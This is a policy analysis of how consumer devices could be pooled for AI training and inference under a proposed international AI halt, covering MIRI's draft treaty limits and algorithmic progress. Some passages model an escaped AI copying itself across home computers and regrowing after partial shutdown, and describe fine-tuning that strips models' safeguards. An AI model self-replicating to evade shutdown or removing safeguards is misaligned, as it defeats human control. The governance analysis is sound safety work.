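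The total computing was small. The network processed about 170,000 tokens per second, equivalent to nine H100s at full speed or about two dozen at a realistic speed. At that pace it would take over 35 years to reach the EU's threshold. Avraham and colleagues contributed a small set of their own machines to the run, and their company operated the service that admitted new machines and assigned them to stages. A government could have stopped more machines from joining by closing that service.

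None of these models would worry a government much. Covenant-72B is roughly as good as Meta's LLaMA-2-70B, which came out in 2023, and anyone can download much stronger models. Pooled training would become a serious concern if it approached the scale of frontier runs, or if people used it to improve existing models.

### How large pooled training could become

Epoch AI found that the compute used in the largest decentralized training runs grew about 600,000-fold between 2020 and 2025, or about 20-fold a year, compared with fivefold a year for frontier models. These runs were still about a thousand times smaller than frontier runs. If both trends continued, decentralized training would catch up in about five and a half years, but Epoch AI considers this unlikely because the networks would run short of hardware.

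Epoch AI uses two past projects to estimate how much hardware decentralized networks could attract. Folding@home, in which volunteers simulated proteins on their own computers, reached 2.4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per second at its peak. A network of that size could perform about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days, similar to the compute behind GPT-4. Bitcoin's network contains about $30 billion of equipment, and the same amount spent on AI chips would be enough for a frontier training run. On this basis, Epoch AI thinks decentralized networks could grow by a factor of 30 to 3,000.

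Folding@home is a closer comparison for what consumers could provide for free, but its protein simulations require little communication between machines, so many of its computers would be less useful for training. Bitcoin miners mostly use specialised chips that cannot train AI, so the Bitcoin comparison only suggests that people will buy an enormous amount of hardware for a decentralized project if it pays them. It does not establish that their existing devices would be enough.

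*Plan A*, in AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* (July 2026), recommends an agreement between the United States and China to regulate AI chips and delay superintelligence until 2040. According to Scott Alexander's blog, Astral Codex Ten, the plan estimates that training one frontier model would take about 5 to 10% of the world's existing phones and computers. Alexander argues that even the Chinese government could not secretly enlist that many devices.

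A rough check of the estimate can start with PCs. Dunnmon and colleagues count 70 to 80 million PCs in the United States with hardware suited to AI, and assume they average 150 trillion 8-bit operations per second. If the United States has a quarter of such machines, about its share of PC shipments, the world has around 300 million. Training generally uses 16-bit arithmetic, which runs at about half the speed. The combined rated speed of 5 to 10% of these PCs, or 15 to 30 million, would then equal that of 1.1 to 2.3 million H100s.

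A frontier run takes around 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, a thousand times as much as Covenant-72B. The Pluralis-8B figures imply that its network used about 22% of its rated speed. At that utilization, the pooled PCs would need 12 to 23 days, ignoring drift between copies of the model. A trillion-parameter model needs about 16 terabytes of memory during training, so a thousand PCs with 16 GB each could hold one copy, and the whole pool could hold 15,000 to 30,000. Training with that many copies would take about seven times as much compute, by Epoch AI's extrapolation, which would lengthen the run to three to five months. That is a plausible length for a frontier project.

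The figure of 5 to 10% is therefore reasonable as an order of magnitude for this class of PC, but the calculation is optimistic. It assumes that the PCs run day and night. At eight hours a day, the run would take 9 to 15 months. It also assumes that a chain of a thousand PCs works as efficiently as Pluralis-8B's seven stages, which nobody has demonstrated, and that the drift trend holds far beyond the eight copies it is based on.

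In one respect, though, the calculation makes pooled training look easier than Plan A suggests. The world has billions of phones and computers, so 15 to 30 million PCs are less than 1% of the total. A project would need 5 to 10% of all devices only if it recruited them at random and got mostly phones, which are slower and have less memory. It would need far fewer if it chose the most powerful machines. Tens of millions of PCs running at full speed for months would still be very hard to keep secret, so Alexander's conclusion probably holds for now.

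This limit may not hold for long if algorithms keep improving. Rahman uses an estimate that the compute needed to train a model to a given level falls by two-thirds each year. If that continued for three years, matching today's frontier run would take about a twenty-seventh of the compute, and a pool of roughly one million good PCs could be enough. A halt on algorithmic research would slow this down. Growth in the number of devices matters less, since at current rates consumer computing capacity will not double until the mid-2030s. *Additional research for Plan A* describes its modelling of secret projects as a best guess, and reports differing intuitions among team members and substantial remaining uncertainty.

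Plan A also relies on the broader premise that governments could trace almost all AI compute. Rodriguez and Cox, summarising the plan, say that about 99% of AI-relevant compute sits in large data centres that governments could require owners to declare. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* reports a similar estimate, that governments could trace 98.5% of existing AI chips. These percentages make sense only if consumer devices are excluded, because by the figures that Dunnmon and colleagues use, American PCs have over a quarter of the country's combined rated capacity for AI work. That capacity is much more relevant to running models than to training them.

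### Running models on pooled devices

Pooled devices can each run their own copy of a model without exchanging gradients or waiting for one another, because requests to the model don't depend on each other. Each device receives a question and returns an answer, which is only a few kilobytes of text, so the slow connections that make pooled training difficult hardly matter.

Dunnmon and colleagues at Stanford propose using idle devices in this way to increase American AI capacity. They estimate that the 70 million PCs would add 30 to 40% to the inference capacity of US data centres. The calculation compares 70 million PCs at 150 trillion operations per second each with 14 million data-centre chips at 2,000 trillion each, which gives a ratio of 37.5%.

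That is probably an overestimate of what the PCs could deliver, because the speed of generating text depends mainly on memory bandwidth. An H100 reads about 3,350 GB per second. If the average PC reads 100 GB per second, as an ordinary laptop might, the same comparison gives 15%. Serving many users at once increases the data centres' advantage. Data-centre capacity is also growing quickly. Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025. Even a much lower share would be a large amount of computing, and a halt that closed data centres would leave it untouched.

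The devices could run only small models, but these are adequate for many purposes. Dunnmon and colleagues cite a study in which models with fewer than 20 billion parameters correctly answered 88.7% of ordinary single questions. That result may not extend to harder work, such as a cyberattack with dozens of steps. Pooling a thousand devices would allow a thousand separate attempts at such an attack at once, but it would not make any one attempt faster, because each step depends on the result of the last. The same applies to an escaped AI system running copies of itself on people's computers.

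Devices can also work together to run a model too large for any one of them, though slowly. Suppose sixteen RTX 5090s in different homes each stored some layers of a trillion-parameter model. If each transfer between them took 50 milliseconds, every token would take at least 0.8 seconds. A 20,000-token answer would take over four hours, about a third of the time a single machine would need to produce it while reading the model from a storage drive. The group could work on many answers at once, so its total output might be useful even if each answer took hours.

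Pooled inference can also contribute to post-training. When a model is trained by trial and error, devices can generate the practice answers separately. They can use a version of the model that is two to five updates old, which gives new weights time to arrive over a slow connection. According to Epoch AI, Prime Intellect used this approach in 2025 to train INTELLECT-2, starting from an existing open-weight model with 32 billion parameters. More than 800 machines contributed, and those generating answers used four times as much compute as those updating the weights.

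For a halt, this is a more immediate problem than training from scratch, because the participants start with a capable model that someone else has already built. Gaming cards could generate most of the practice answers, but updating all the weights of a 32-billion-parameter model takes about 512 GB of memory. The participants would still need access to a data-centre server unless they trained only a small set of added weights or divided the model among many cards, as Pluralis did.

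## What a halt would have to cover

*Coverage* is the share of relevant devices that a halt can stop. The coverage a government needs depends on the danger. Misuse needs only one uncovered device, while pooled training needs millions. Self-copying AI falls in between, because the harm grows with the number of copies.

### How much coverage each danger demands

If 100 million devices can run a dangerous model and a halt covers 99.9% of them, 100,000 remain uncovered. The halt would stop 999 of every 1,000 would-be attackers if those devices were scattered at random and their owners could not sell them. But someone planning an attack can look for an uncovered device, and used graphics cards are cheap. To stop a determined person, the halt has to cover nearly every device, or uncovered devices have to be so scarce that buying one is difficult or attracts attention. Partial coverage helps mainly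 against people who act on impulse or lack the skill to get around it.

Training pooled across many devices is easier to block. If a training run needs a share *s* of all devices, a halt blocks it once coverage exceeds 1 − *s*. Plan A's lower estimate for a frontier run is 5% of the world's phones and computers, so coverage above 95% would be enough if the uncovered devices were typical. But a project that chose powerful machines would need only about 15 million PCs, or 5% of the PCs suited to AI and less than 1% of all devices. A halt could cover 95% of all devices and still miss more suitable PCs than the project needs. Governments should therefore measure coverage among devices that can do the training rather than all devices.

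The 95% figure is not a sharp boundary either, because a smaller pool can run for longer. Coverage of 99% would leave about 3 million of the 300 million suitable PCs uncovered. A run that 15 million PCs could finish in five months would take 3 million about two years, or somewhat less because a smaller pool loses less work to drift between copies. But the calculation assumes that every uncovered device takes part. If only one owner in ten joined, the project would need 150 million uncovered PCs, and coverage of just over 50% would stop it from reaching full size. But a project that hijacked PCs with malware would not need their owners' consent.

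A halt would not need to cover individual devices if a government could shut down the network that connects them. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) calls peer-to-peer training a "no off-switch problem" because regulators have no single point of control. A fully decentralized network does lack one, but Pluralis-8B, the largest run described above that used mostly consumer hardware, relied on a central service to admit new machines.

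Suppose that an AI system outside human control has a million copies running on randomly chosen devices. A halt that covers 99% of devices leaves 10,000 copies running, and one that covers 99.99% leaves 100. Whether 10,000 is tolerable depends on what each copy can do. The remaining copies can also spread again. If 1% of 300 million suitable PCs remain uncovered, they have room for 3 million copies, and 10,000 copies need fewer than seven doublings to return to a million. A brief shutdown would therefore achieve little unless people used the time to find and delete the remaining copies.

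*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) cites a RAND report on extreme measures against an AI system that can copy itself, including high-altitude electromagnetic pulses and a shutdown of the global internet. Even these might fail, since some data centres are shielded against pulses. Barnett adds that some self-copying systems might spread widely without being able to cause large-scale harm.

### The limits in MIRI's draft agreement

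MIRI's draft agreement of November 2025 puts numbers on what a halt would stop. It would require the United States, China and any other members to apply these limits:

| Activity | Rule |
|---|---|
| Training up to 10²² FLOP | No approval needed |
| Training from 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Developer reports the run; American and Chinese inspectors must approve it |
| Post-training above 10²³ FLOP | Prohibited |
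| Any training above 10²⁴ FLOP | Prohibited |
| Holding more than 16 H100-equivalents together | Only in a declared, monitored facility |

The ban on training begins slightly below the compute used to train DeepSeek-V3, about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Post-training includes any further training of a model that existed before the agreement. MIRI accepts that governments could not stop people from using weights that are already public, and aims instead to prevent large modifications. It calls all the numbers best guesses that need further study.

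The hardware limit applies to chips in the same place, chips linked at more than 25 gigabits per second, and chips "networked to perform workloads together". The last condition has no minimum speed, so PCs in separate homes that train one model over broadband would count as a single cluster. The Pluralis-8B network had a rated capacity of about 40 H100-equivalents, which the agreement would allow only in a monitored facility. Its 2.6 × 10²² FLOP of training would also have needed approval. The draft therefore already covers pooled home devices, and the difficulty would be finding them.

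Smaller holdings may stay where they are, unmonitored, as long as their owners do not combine them into a larger cluster, move them between sites to defeat monitoring, or use them for prohibited training. Governments would make "reasonable efforts" to notice anyone assembling a new cluster. MIRI's commentary suggests monitoring chip sales above one H100-equivalent, or about five RTX 5090s, but does not require owners to register every chip. Someone with one gaming card would therefore have legal duties, but nobody would routinely check whether they complied.

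MIRI chose a limit of 16 partly because smaller clusters are harder to find. It expects governments to find sites with 100,000 chips easily, is unsure about sites with 1,000, and thinks the search may become quite difficult below 100. The limit might still have to drop to eight. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, an earlier version on the If Anyone Builds It website, notes that 16 is twice the number Yudkowsky and Soares treat as clearly safe in their book.

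### What the limits allow in practice

How long a training run takes depends on the hardware's speed and how fully the software uses it:

time = total FLOP ÷ (number of chips × FLOP per second per chip × share of speed used)

An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. Fifteen H100s, just under the limit, perform about 6 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second at 40% utilization. The table compares them with RTX 5090 gaming cards at the same utilization.

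| Hardware | 10²² FLOP | 10²³ FLOP | 10²⁴ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 H100s | 19 days | 193 days | 5.3 years |
| 75 RTX 5090s | 18 days | 184 days | 5 years |
| 8 RTX 5090s | 173 days | 4.7 years | 47 years |
| 1 RTX 5090 | 3.8 years | 38 years | 380 years |

MIRI makes more generous assumptions about the hardware. It calculates that sixteen H100s, running 8-bit arithmetic at 50% utilization, would take 7.3 days to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴. At that rate, 10²³ would take 73 days. The limit on training from scratch is therefore fairly secure, since few people would run half a million dollars of equipment for two to five years to produce a model weaker than ones they can download. The post-training limit is less secure, because someone could start from a capable open-weight model and exceed the limit in two and a half to six and a half months on hardware that nobody monitors.

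Few households own anything close to the limit. According to MIRI's summary of the draft, an H100 has 3 to 10 times the capacity of most consumer PC hardware. An RTX 5090 is within that range, with a little over a fifth of an H100's capacity in the format used here, and it takes 76 of them to exceed the limit. They would cost about $380,000 at late-2026 prices and draw 44 kilowatts. The average AI-capable PC in Dunnmon and colleagues' figures is slower than MIRI's range implies, and it would take over 200 of those. These counts depend on how the rules rate a card. A rating based on a card's fastest mode of arithmetic could be higher, in which case it would take fewer cards to reach the limit.

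Because the limits leave a wide margin to protect households, they do almost nothing to prevent misuse. The home fine-tuning run described earlier uses about 6,000 times less compute than the reporting threshold. The draft also lets people keep running existing models, since that isn't training. It aims to prevent the development of more capable models and assumes that those already in circulation are not catastrophically dangerous.

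Several clusters that each stay under the limit could together exceed the prohibited amount of training, so Rahman proposes a second limit of 1,280 GB of high-bandwidth memory per cluster. Gaming cards use a different type of memory, so that limit would not apply to a collection of them.

### How better algorithms lower the limit

A fixed limit on compute works only while dangerous models need more compute than it allows. As algorithms improve, developers can reach the same capability with less. If the compute needed falls by a factor *r* each year, the time it takes to fall by a factor *F* is:

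years = ln *F* ÷ ln *r*

The first results column shows how long it would take for the compute needed to train a model to fall a hundredfold. A model that once required 10²⁴ FLOP would then need only 10²², the amount anyone may use without approval. The last column shows how long it would take before one RTX 5090, at 40% utilization for a year, could match a present-day frontier run of about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The last column ignores memory, a serious omission because the card can fully train a model of only about 2 billion parameters.

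| Yearly fall in compute needed | Hundredfold fall | Frontier run on one card in a year |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 4.2 years | 11 years |
| 6-fold | 2.6 years | 6.8 years |
| 16-fold | 1.7 years | 4.4 years |
| 60-fold | 1.1 years | 3 years |

To keep the same protection, governments would have to lower the hardware limit as quickly as the compute requirement fell. If the requirement fell 3-fold each year, a limit of 16 H100-equivalents would have to drop to 5.3 after one year, 1.8 after two, 0.6 after three and 0.2 after four, which is slightly less than one RTX 5090. MIRI concludes that on this trend any verification regime that isn't draconian would last only a few years, and this is its main argument for restricting research as well. Barnett says compute-based governance would probably become infeasible if one consumer graphics card were enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model.

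The 3-fold rate comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), which analysed models from 2012 to 2023 and found that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every 8.4 months (95% confidence interval 4.5 to 14.3 months). That is a 2.7-fold fall a year, with a range of 1.8 to 6.3. A 6-fold rate is near the fast end of that range, and at the slow end a hundredfold fall would take almost eight years. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists two similar estimates: Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, guessed about 4-fold in 2025, and a study of the falling price of open models put the rate at about 3-fold.

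MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives the fastest rates, with the training compute needed for a given capability falling 16-fold to 60-fold a year. It fits a trend line through the models from 2023 to 2025 that used the least training compute for their capability, and includes improvements from post-training. This measures how quickly other developers can match, with less compute, what a leading developer has already achieved. That is the more relevant question during a halt, since anyone working illegally would start by reproducing known capabilities. But the estimate may be too high. Later models are more likely to have had training aimed at the benchmarks, and some reach their scores by reasoning for longer, which moves compute from training to inference instead of saving it.

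No one knows with much confidence which rate is right. According to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, nearly all the evidence points to a severalfold fall each year, possibly tenfold or more, but relaxing some statistical assumptions could change certain estimates by almost a factor of ten. Epoch AI also thinks that better training data, rather than better algorithms, may account for most of the progress. If so, a ban on algorithmic research would leave much of the problem unaddressed, and good datasets that are already public would remain available.

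Small developers also appear to gain less from new algorithms. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to account for an estimated 22,000-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023. They removed modern improvements from small models one at a time and measured how much more compute the models needed. When they combined their results with estimates from other studies, they could account for less than a hundredfold gain at small scale, or at most about 1.5-fold a year.

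Most of the missing gain appeared to come from changes that help more as models grow. The main one was the transformer, the architecture behind modern language models. In one comparison it was 7.9 times as efficient as the older design at a modest level of performance and 29 times as efficient at a higher one. Extrapolating to the compute that developers used in 2017 made it about 77 times as efficient. If this pattern continues, a cap on training compute would itself slow efficiency gains, because developers could no longer reach the scale at which new methods help most.

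That is encouraging for a halt, but the evidence covers only very small models. The largest transformer that Gundlach and colleagues trained had 29 million parameters, about a thousandth as many as a model that fits on a 24 GB gaming card. Their experiments also focused on architecture and left out most improvements in data and post-training, which matter a lot for adapting existing models.

Progress can also come in jumps. MIRI cites an estimate that the transformer alone cut the compute needed 7.2-fold. That is well below Gundlach and colleagues' figure, but it still equals almost two years of progress at the 3-fold rate. The draft allows the head of its technical body to lower the limits immediately for 30 days, after which the American and Chinese members of its council must agree to keep the lower limits. This procedure could handle a sudden advance in large-scale training, but it would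 be much less useful if the new limit immediately made millions of gaming cards subject to monitoring.

### The legal definition of a consumer chip

If the limit fell that far, governments might want to exempt consumer devices by law, and would need to define them. American export controls introduced in 2022 and expanded in 2023 come closest to a definition. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes three criteria in the controls: a chip's total performance, its performance relative to its size, and whether the maker "designed or marketed" it for use in a data centre.

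The marketing criterion is easy to apply to a typical gaming card but is a poor guide to what a chip can do. Nvidia's RTX PRO 6000, for example, is a desktop card with three times the memory of an RTX 5090, and people buy it for AI work. A rule covering only hardware marketed for data centres could exempt a card sold solely for desktops. A rule covering hardware marketed for AI would include that card, but also many ordinary laptops, whose makers now advertise AI features.

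A performance limit avoids arguments about how a chip is marketed, but over time it covers products that nobody meant to control. The US government did not list CPUs among the chips it intended to restrict, but CSET found that three Tachyum Prodigy processors and Tesla's D1 chip might need a full export licence for China, and that 13 of Intel's Xeon data-centre processors might need an expedited one. Chip designers had added units for multiplying matrices, the main operation in AI, to make the processors better at running models. CSET expected more CPUs to cross the limits as designers continued to do this. Gaming cards have also reached the limits, and Nvidia made the RTX 4090D, a less powerful version of its RTX 4090, for sale in China.

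Another possible test is the type of memory a chip uses. Under the export rules, chip factories must look more closely at any design that combines high-bandwidth memory with more than 50 billion transistors. Most data-centre AI chips have high-bandwidth memory, but gaming cards do not and few CPUs do. A rule based on memory type would therefore exempt nearly all consumer hardware with little dispute. It would suit a halt aimed at large-scale training but would be useless against misuse, because the exempt cards include those that run the best small models.

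These tests all classify products, but the danger depends on how people use them. A graphics card uses much of the same hardware to draw a game and to run a language model. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites a critic named Mueller, who argues that AI compute is "just distributed computing", so governing it would require total control over computing in general, which he considers unrealistic at best. His objection is weak against rules for large clusters, which most people never own, but much stronger against rules for individual devices.

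MIRI avoids the problem where it can. Its draft acknowledges that no clear line separates AI chips from other chips, and counts any hardware that people can effectively repurpose for AI. The rule applies to the total capacity in one cluster, so seventy-six gaming cards are treated the same as seventeen H100s. The draft's trade rules, however, define a chip as advanced if its maker used a 28-nanometre or finer process, which includes the main processor of practically any recent phone or PC. Members could sell such chips to countries outside the agreement only with authorisation and tracking. Read literally, that would extend to the chips inside ordinary phones and laptops.

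### What must stop and what must keep working

A halt has to restrict inference only once a "catastrophically dangerous" model exists. Barnett uses this term for a model that could cause catastrophic harm directly, give substantial help in developing another model that could, or be modified to do either. Until such a model exists, people can go on running the models they have. After that, governments have to control the hardware that can run it, which may be a cluster of only a few chips even if training took 10,000 to 100,000.

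Deleting the model would not solve the problem, because nobody knows how to prove to a rival country that every copy is gone. Training spreads copies across many chips, and the largest open models take up only about a terabyte, which fits on an ordinary storage drive. If the public obtained the weights of a dangerous model small enough to run on unmonitored hardware, Barnett thinks stopping people from running it could become effectively impossible. He also warns that there is no reliable test for when a model has become this dangerous, so a government may not know in time whether its halt needs to cover inference.

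A halt could not simply switch off the AI functions of consumer devices, because phones use small neural networks for voice typing and photo search, and many games use them to sharpen images. MIRI admits that its draft's definition of AI may be too broad and says the definition should not cover spellcheckers or image recognition. A workable halt would have to distinguish dangerous models from other software on the same chip.

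The table applies the draft's limits to each class of device and adds restrictions on models that meet Barnett's definition, here called dangerous models.

| Devices | Training | Post-training | Inference | Must keep working |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data centres and other clusters above 16 H100-equivalents | Stop above 10²⁴ FLOP; require approval from 10²² | Stop above 10²³ FLOP and for any dangerous model; require approval from 10²² | Stop dangerous models | Existing AI services, approved medical AI, ordinary cloud computing |
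| Home devices pooled over the internet | Same limits, counted across the whole pool; stop unmonitored pools above 16 H100-equivalents | Same limits, counted across the whole pool | Stop dangerous models, including self-copying ones | Volunteer science projects, video calls, file sharing |
| Groups of gaming or workstation cards below 16 H100-equivalents | Stop unapproved runs above 10²² FLOP | Stop unapproved runs above 10²² FLOP and any adaptation of a dangerous model | Stop dangerous models | Film and design work, small-scale research |
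| Single gaming PCs | Nothing to stop at present | Stop adaptation of dangerous models | Stop dangerous models that fit | Games, video editing, harmless local models |
| Laptops, phones and consoles | Nothing to stop at present | Stop adaptation of dangerous models, where possible at all | Stop dangerous models that fit | Emergency calls, payments, navigation, voice typing, games |

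## Keeping dangerous models and methods from reaching consumer devices

A gaming card can do little harm unless its owner has a dangerous model to run on it. If such models never spread, and the amount of hardware needed to build one never fell, consumer devices would not need an off switch. Acting before models and methods spread means dealing with developers and download sites instead of hundreds of millions of device owners. But a single failure can be permanent, because nobody can recall a file that thousands of people have copied.

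Barnett and colleagues list six ways to limit the spread of models and methods, and rate how ready the technology is for each. They give a High rating to limits on open release and to controlled access, which lets approved users query a model without having its weights. Security for weights and security for algorithmic secrets get Medium. Models that run only on particular hardware and models that nobody can fine-tune for dangerous purposes get Low. The ratings don't account for politics, the main obstacle to limiting open release.

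### Security for weights

A developer that keeps its model closed still has to stop people from stealing it. One defence is to limit how fast data can leave the data centre. At one megabyte per second, a terabyte of weights takes more than eleven days to copy out, which gives the owner some time to notice. The limit gives less protection to models small enough for consumer hardware, because a 17 GB model, which fits on a gaming card, takes under five hours.

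Someone who stole a very large model would need a cluster of workstations to run it. They could then train a smaller model to imitate its answers, which is called *distillation*, and the smaller model might fit on a gaming card. Distillation would probably lose some of the original's ability, but it could still bring the rest to home devices.

### Limits on open release

To limit open release, a government has to decide which models are too dangerous to publish. Testing only the developer's original version is not enough. According to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), developers have to consider the whole range of versions others could make by fine-tuning the model, editing its weights or merging it with another. The framework recommends that auditors get full access to the weights, and that developers try to make the model dangerous themselves before releasing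 it.

Few developers of open-weight models report testing the effects of harmful fine-tuning before release. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) identifies only one frontier example, OpenAI's gpt-oss. A government that wanted to set a limit now would have little evidence to base it on.

A rule to keep dangerous models off consumer devices would have to take effect quickly. Small open models trail the frontier by about a year or less on benchmarks, so a dangerous capability in a closed model gives some warning that open models may soon have it too. A rule that took two years to negotiate would probably take effect after the models it was meant to stop had been released.

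### Removing a model after release

Once a model is public, there is "no way to implement a wholesale rollback" of existing copies, according to the International AI Safety Report, as quoted in *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025). A government can still order websites to take the file down. Much of the traffic goes through one site, Hugging Face, which hosted more than 200,000 text-generation models in July 2025, according to *Beyond the Binary* (2026).

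Removing a model from a download site slows its spread, but anyone who already has a copy can keep running it and share it with others. At the average American upload speed, sending a 17 GB file takes 40 minutes.

A takedown could still make a model harder for casual users to find. It would also make it harder for people who strip out a model's safeguards to share the result. The benefit depends on speed. A takedown within hours might leave only a few copies, held by people the authorities could trace, but evidence that a model is dangerous may emerge only after months of use.

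### Models that run only on particular hardware

A developer could try to make stolen weights useless outside its own data centres. One way is to encrypt them so that only chips holding a secret key can read them. Another is to design the model around the features of one kind of chip, so that it runs badly on others. *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, from the research organisation Forethought, suggests a similar approach for legitimate AI projects, which would make their software very inefficient on the hardware of secret projects.

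Both methods have gaps. Encryption fails if someone extracts the key or copies the weights after the chip has decrypted them. A model designed for one chip still consists of numbers and ordinary arithmetic, so a skilled person could rewrite the software for another chip, though it would run more slowly. The slowdown would matter a great deal to someone training a frontier model, but less to someone who wanted a single answer. Neither method helps when a developer deliberately publishes an ordinary copy.

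### Models that resist harmful adaptation

Developers usually add safeguards at the end of training by teaching the model to refuse certain requests. The dangerous knowledge stays in the weights, and a small amount of further training can make it accessible again. Researchers have tried to make safeguards harder to undo, but O'Brien and colleagues report that fine-tuning could consistently defeat the existing methods within several hundred steps.

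O'Brien and colleagues tried to prevent models from learning about areas of biology relevant to weapons. They trained several models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens, and for some of them, they first removed text about those areas. A program flagged documents that contained at least two terms from a list. The strictest filter removed everything flagged, which came to 8.4% of documents in the main stage of training and 9.4% in the final stage. In another version, a small model reviewed some of the flagged documents and restored the harmless ones. This two-stage filter used less than 1% of the compute that training did.

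The researchers tested the models with multiple-choice questions on harmless knowledge that stands in for dangerous knowledge. The filtered models did poorly on these questions but showed no loss of unrelated abilities. The researchers then tried to teach them the missing material by fine-tuning them for up to 10,000 steps on 300 million tokens. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much fine-tuning as models with the best earlier safeguards.

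Filtering did not stop a model from using dangerous information supplied to it, for instance through a search tool. Circuit breaking, which trains a model so that harmful subjects scramble its internal processing, helped with this. But no defence or combination of defences that the researchers tried withstood an attack that used both fine-tuning and supplied information.

The models were also weak by 2025 standards. The researchers stopped training once a model could score 50% on a four-choice test of the stand-in knowledge. A more capable model might work out some of the missing facts from general biology, which the experiment doesn't test.

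Resisting 10,000 steps is limited protection because an attack of that length takes little compute. The longest attack took about 1.2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, by the usual rule of 6 operations per parameter per token. One RTX 5090 at 40% utilization could do that much arithmetic in under two days. That total is also about 1/800 of the level at which MIRI's draft agreement would require approval, so a halt built on training limits would not detect it. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* similarly notes that even thousands of steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars, presumably on data-centre chips.

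Filtering training data is probably better suited to biology than to cyberattacks, which are the more immediate danger from home devices. A model without most weapons-related biology can still be useful to nearly everyone. But finding flaws in software takes much the same knowledge as writing and repairing it, and programming is one of the main things people want from these models. Filtering also has to happen before training, so it does nothing about models already in circulation.

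Defences have been hard to compare because each group of researchers chose its own attacks and measures. *TamperBench* (2026) introduced a common test and applied nine attacks to 21 open-weight models, some with added defences. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* concludes that current off-the-shelf safeguards typically fail across the full range of changes a user could make. For now, a government should assume that anyone with a suitable graphics card and some skill can remove a published model's safeguards.

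### MIRI's restrictions on research

Keeping weights secret would achieve little if new methods let people build equivalent models on cheap hardware. MIRI's draft agreement would therefore restrict four kinds of research:

- training methods that would bring general-purpose models significantly closer to superintelligence, or dramatically cut the compute they need
- decentralized training methods that would allow the development of superintelligence outside monitored facilities, or help people evade the compute limits
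- advances in manufacturing AI chips
- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips

The item on decentralized training would probably cover further work on methods that let home computers train a model together. MIRI adds that the list might have to grow to include, for example, research into consumer hardware that trains AI efficiently. Work on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis or drug discovery, would stay legal as long as it did not advance general abilities.

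An international body would classify restricted research as either *controlled*, which could continue under monitoring, or *banned*, which member countries would have to stop people from conducting, funding, teaching or publishing. Each country would set up an agency to stay in touch with researchers in neighbouring fields and to penalise violations. The agency would also provide a secure way to report banned discoveries made by accident.

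To check compliance, American and Chinese officials would interview researchers, and the international body would monitor where people with the relevant experience work. Auditors would be based inside some organisations. Inspectors would examine the methods used in medium-sized training runs, since an unfamiliar algorithm could be a sign of banned research. MIRI considers all this feasible partly because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to such research. But many more people can apply a method once it is published, and the draft cannot withdraw methods such as low-communication training, which has been public since 2023.

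MIRI cites several precedents. Under the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946, information about nuclear weapons is secret from the moment someone creates it, even if that person works for a private company. In 1975, biologists meeting at Asilomar in California agreed not to do certain dangerous experiments with DNA. The US government used arms export rules to restrict cryptography until 1996.

Cryptography is the closest of these precedents to AI algorithms because an encryption method works on any computer, while someone who learns how to build a nuclear weapon still needs rare materials. It is also the least encouraging, since the government relaxed its export controls and strong encryption is now standard on ordinary phones. The controls may have delayed its spread, and a similar delay could be useful during a halt on AI, but a halt lasting decades would need more.

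### Plan A's ban on new open-weight models

Axios' *First look* (2026) reported that Plan A aims to slow the arrival of superintelligence, which its designers do not think people can prevent altogether. According to Astral Codex Ten, the United States and China would stop allowing companies to train new open-weight models after 2030, but nobody would search people's computers for old ones. Companies would keep their weights private but would have to publish the research behind them.

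Publishing the research is meant to preserve one of the main benefits of open weights, that no single company or government controls the technology. Any company with enough compute could use the research to build a comparable model. They would all be under the same ceiling on compute, and smaller powers would receive a share of compute for joining. The plan's designers predict that by 2035 about ten companies in three to six countries would each have at least a quarter as much compute as the leader.

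Scott Alexander suggests that the ban might change little in practice. Recent open-weight models cost over $100 million to train, and if a model in 2030 costs $10 billion, few companies may want to give it away. That argument is weaker for consumer devices, because a model small enough to run on a gaming card usually costs far less to train than the largest models.

The ban would stop the supply of new models to owners of such devices, but they would still have everything released up to 2030. If small models still trail the frontier by about a year, a gaming card could then run a model that scores close to the best models of 2029 on benchmarks. In the AI Futures Project's scenario, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030 without government action, so the models of 2029 would already be extremely capable. On those assumptions, 2030 looks late for a ban meant to keep dangerous models off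 home computers.

### Whether published algorithms would lower the hardware needed

Published algorithms would let people outside the monitored data centres do more with the same hardware. According to Forethought, companies under Plan A could research new algorithms as long as they published them, and regulators would then decide which were too dangerous to use. Forethought worries that banned techniques would accumulate in public, so that a country or company that broke the agreement could adopt them all at once. Anyone with a gaming card would have access to the same techniques, and a regulator who can inspect a data centre has no easy way to find out what someone runs at home.

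The size of the effect depends on how fast algorithms improve. The low estimate given earlier for a frontier run on pooled PCs was 15 million machines running for about five months. If efficiency at small scale rises 1.5-fold a year, the upper figure implied by Gundlach and colleagues' experiments, ten years of published progress would cut the compute needed about 58-fold, and roughly 260,000 PCs could match today's frontier run in the same time. At 3-fold a year, the compute needed would fall about 59,000-fold. A few hundred PCs would then be fast enough but would have too little memory to hold a model of today's frontier size during training.

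Plan A would probably keep progress well below the faster rate, because it pauses software improvements at first and relies on compute growth instead. The calculation also assumes that everything useful reaches the public and works on home hardware. Some of the most valuable advances may do neither, such as large sets of practice problems or methods that help only on very large runs. Forethought recommends favouring algorithms that depend on scale for this reason, and Gundlach and colleagues' results suggest that many important ones do.

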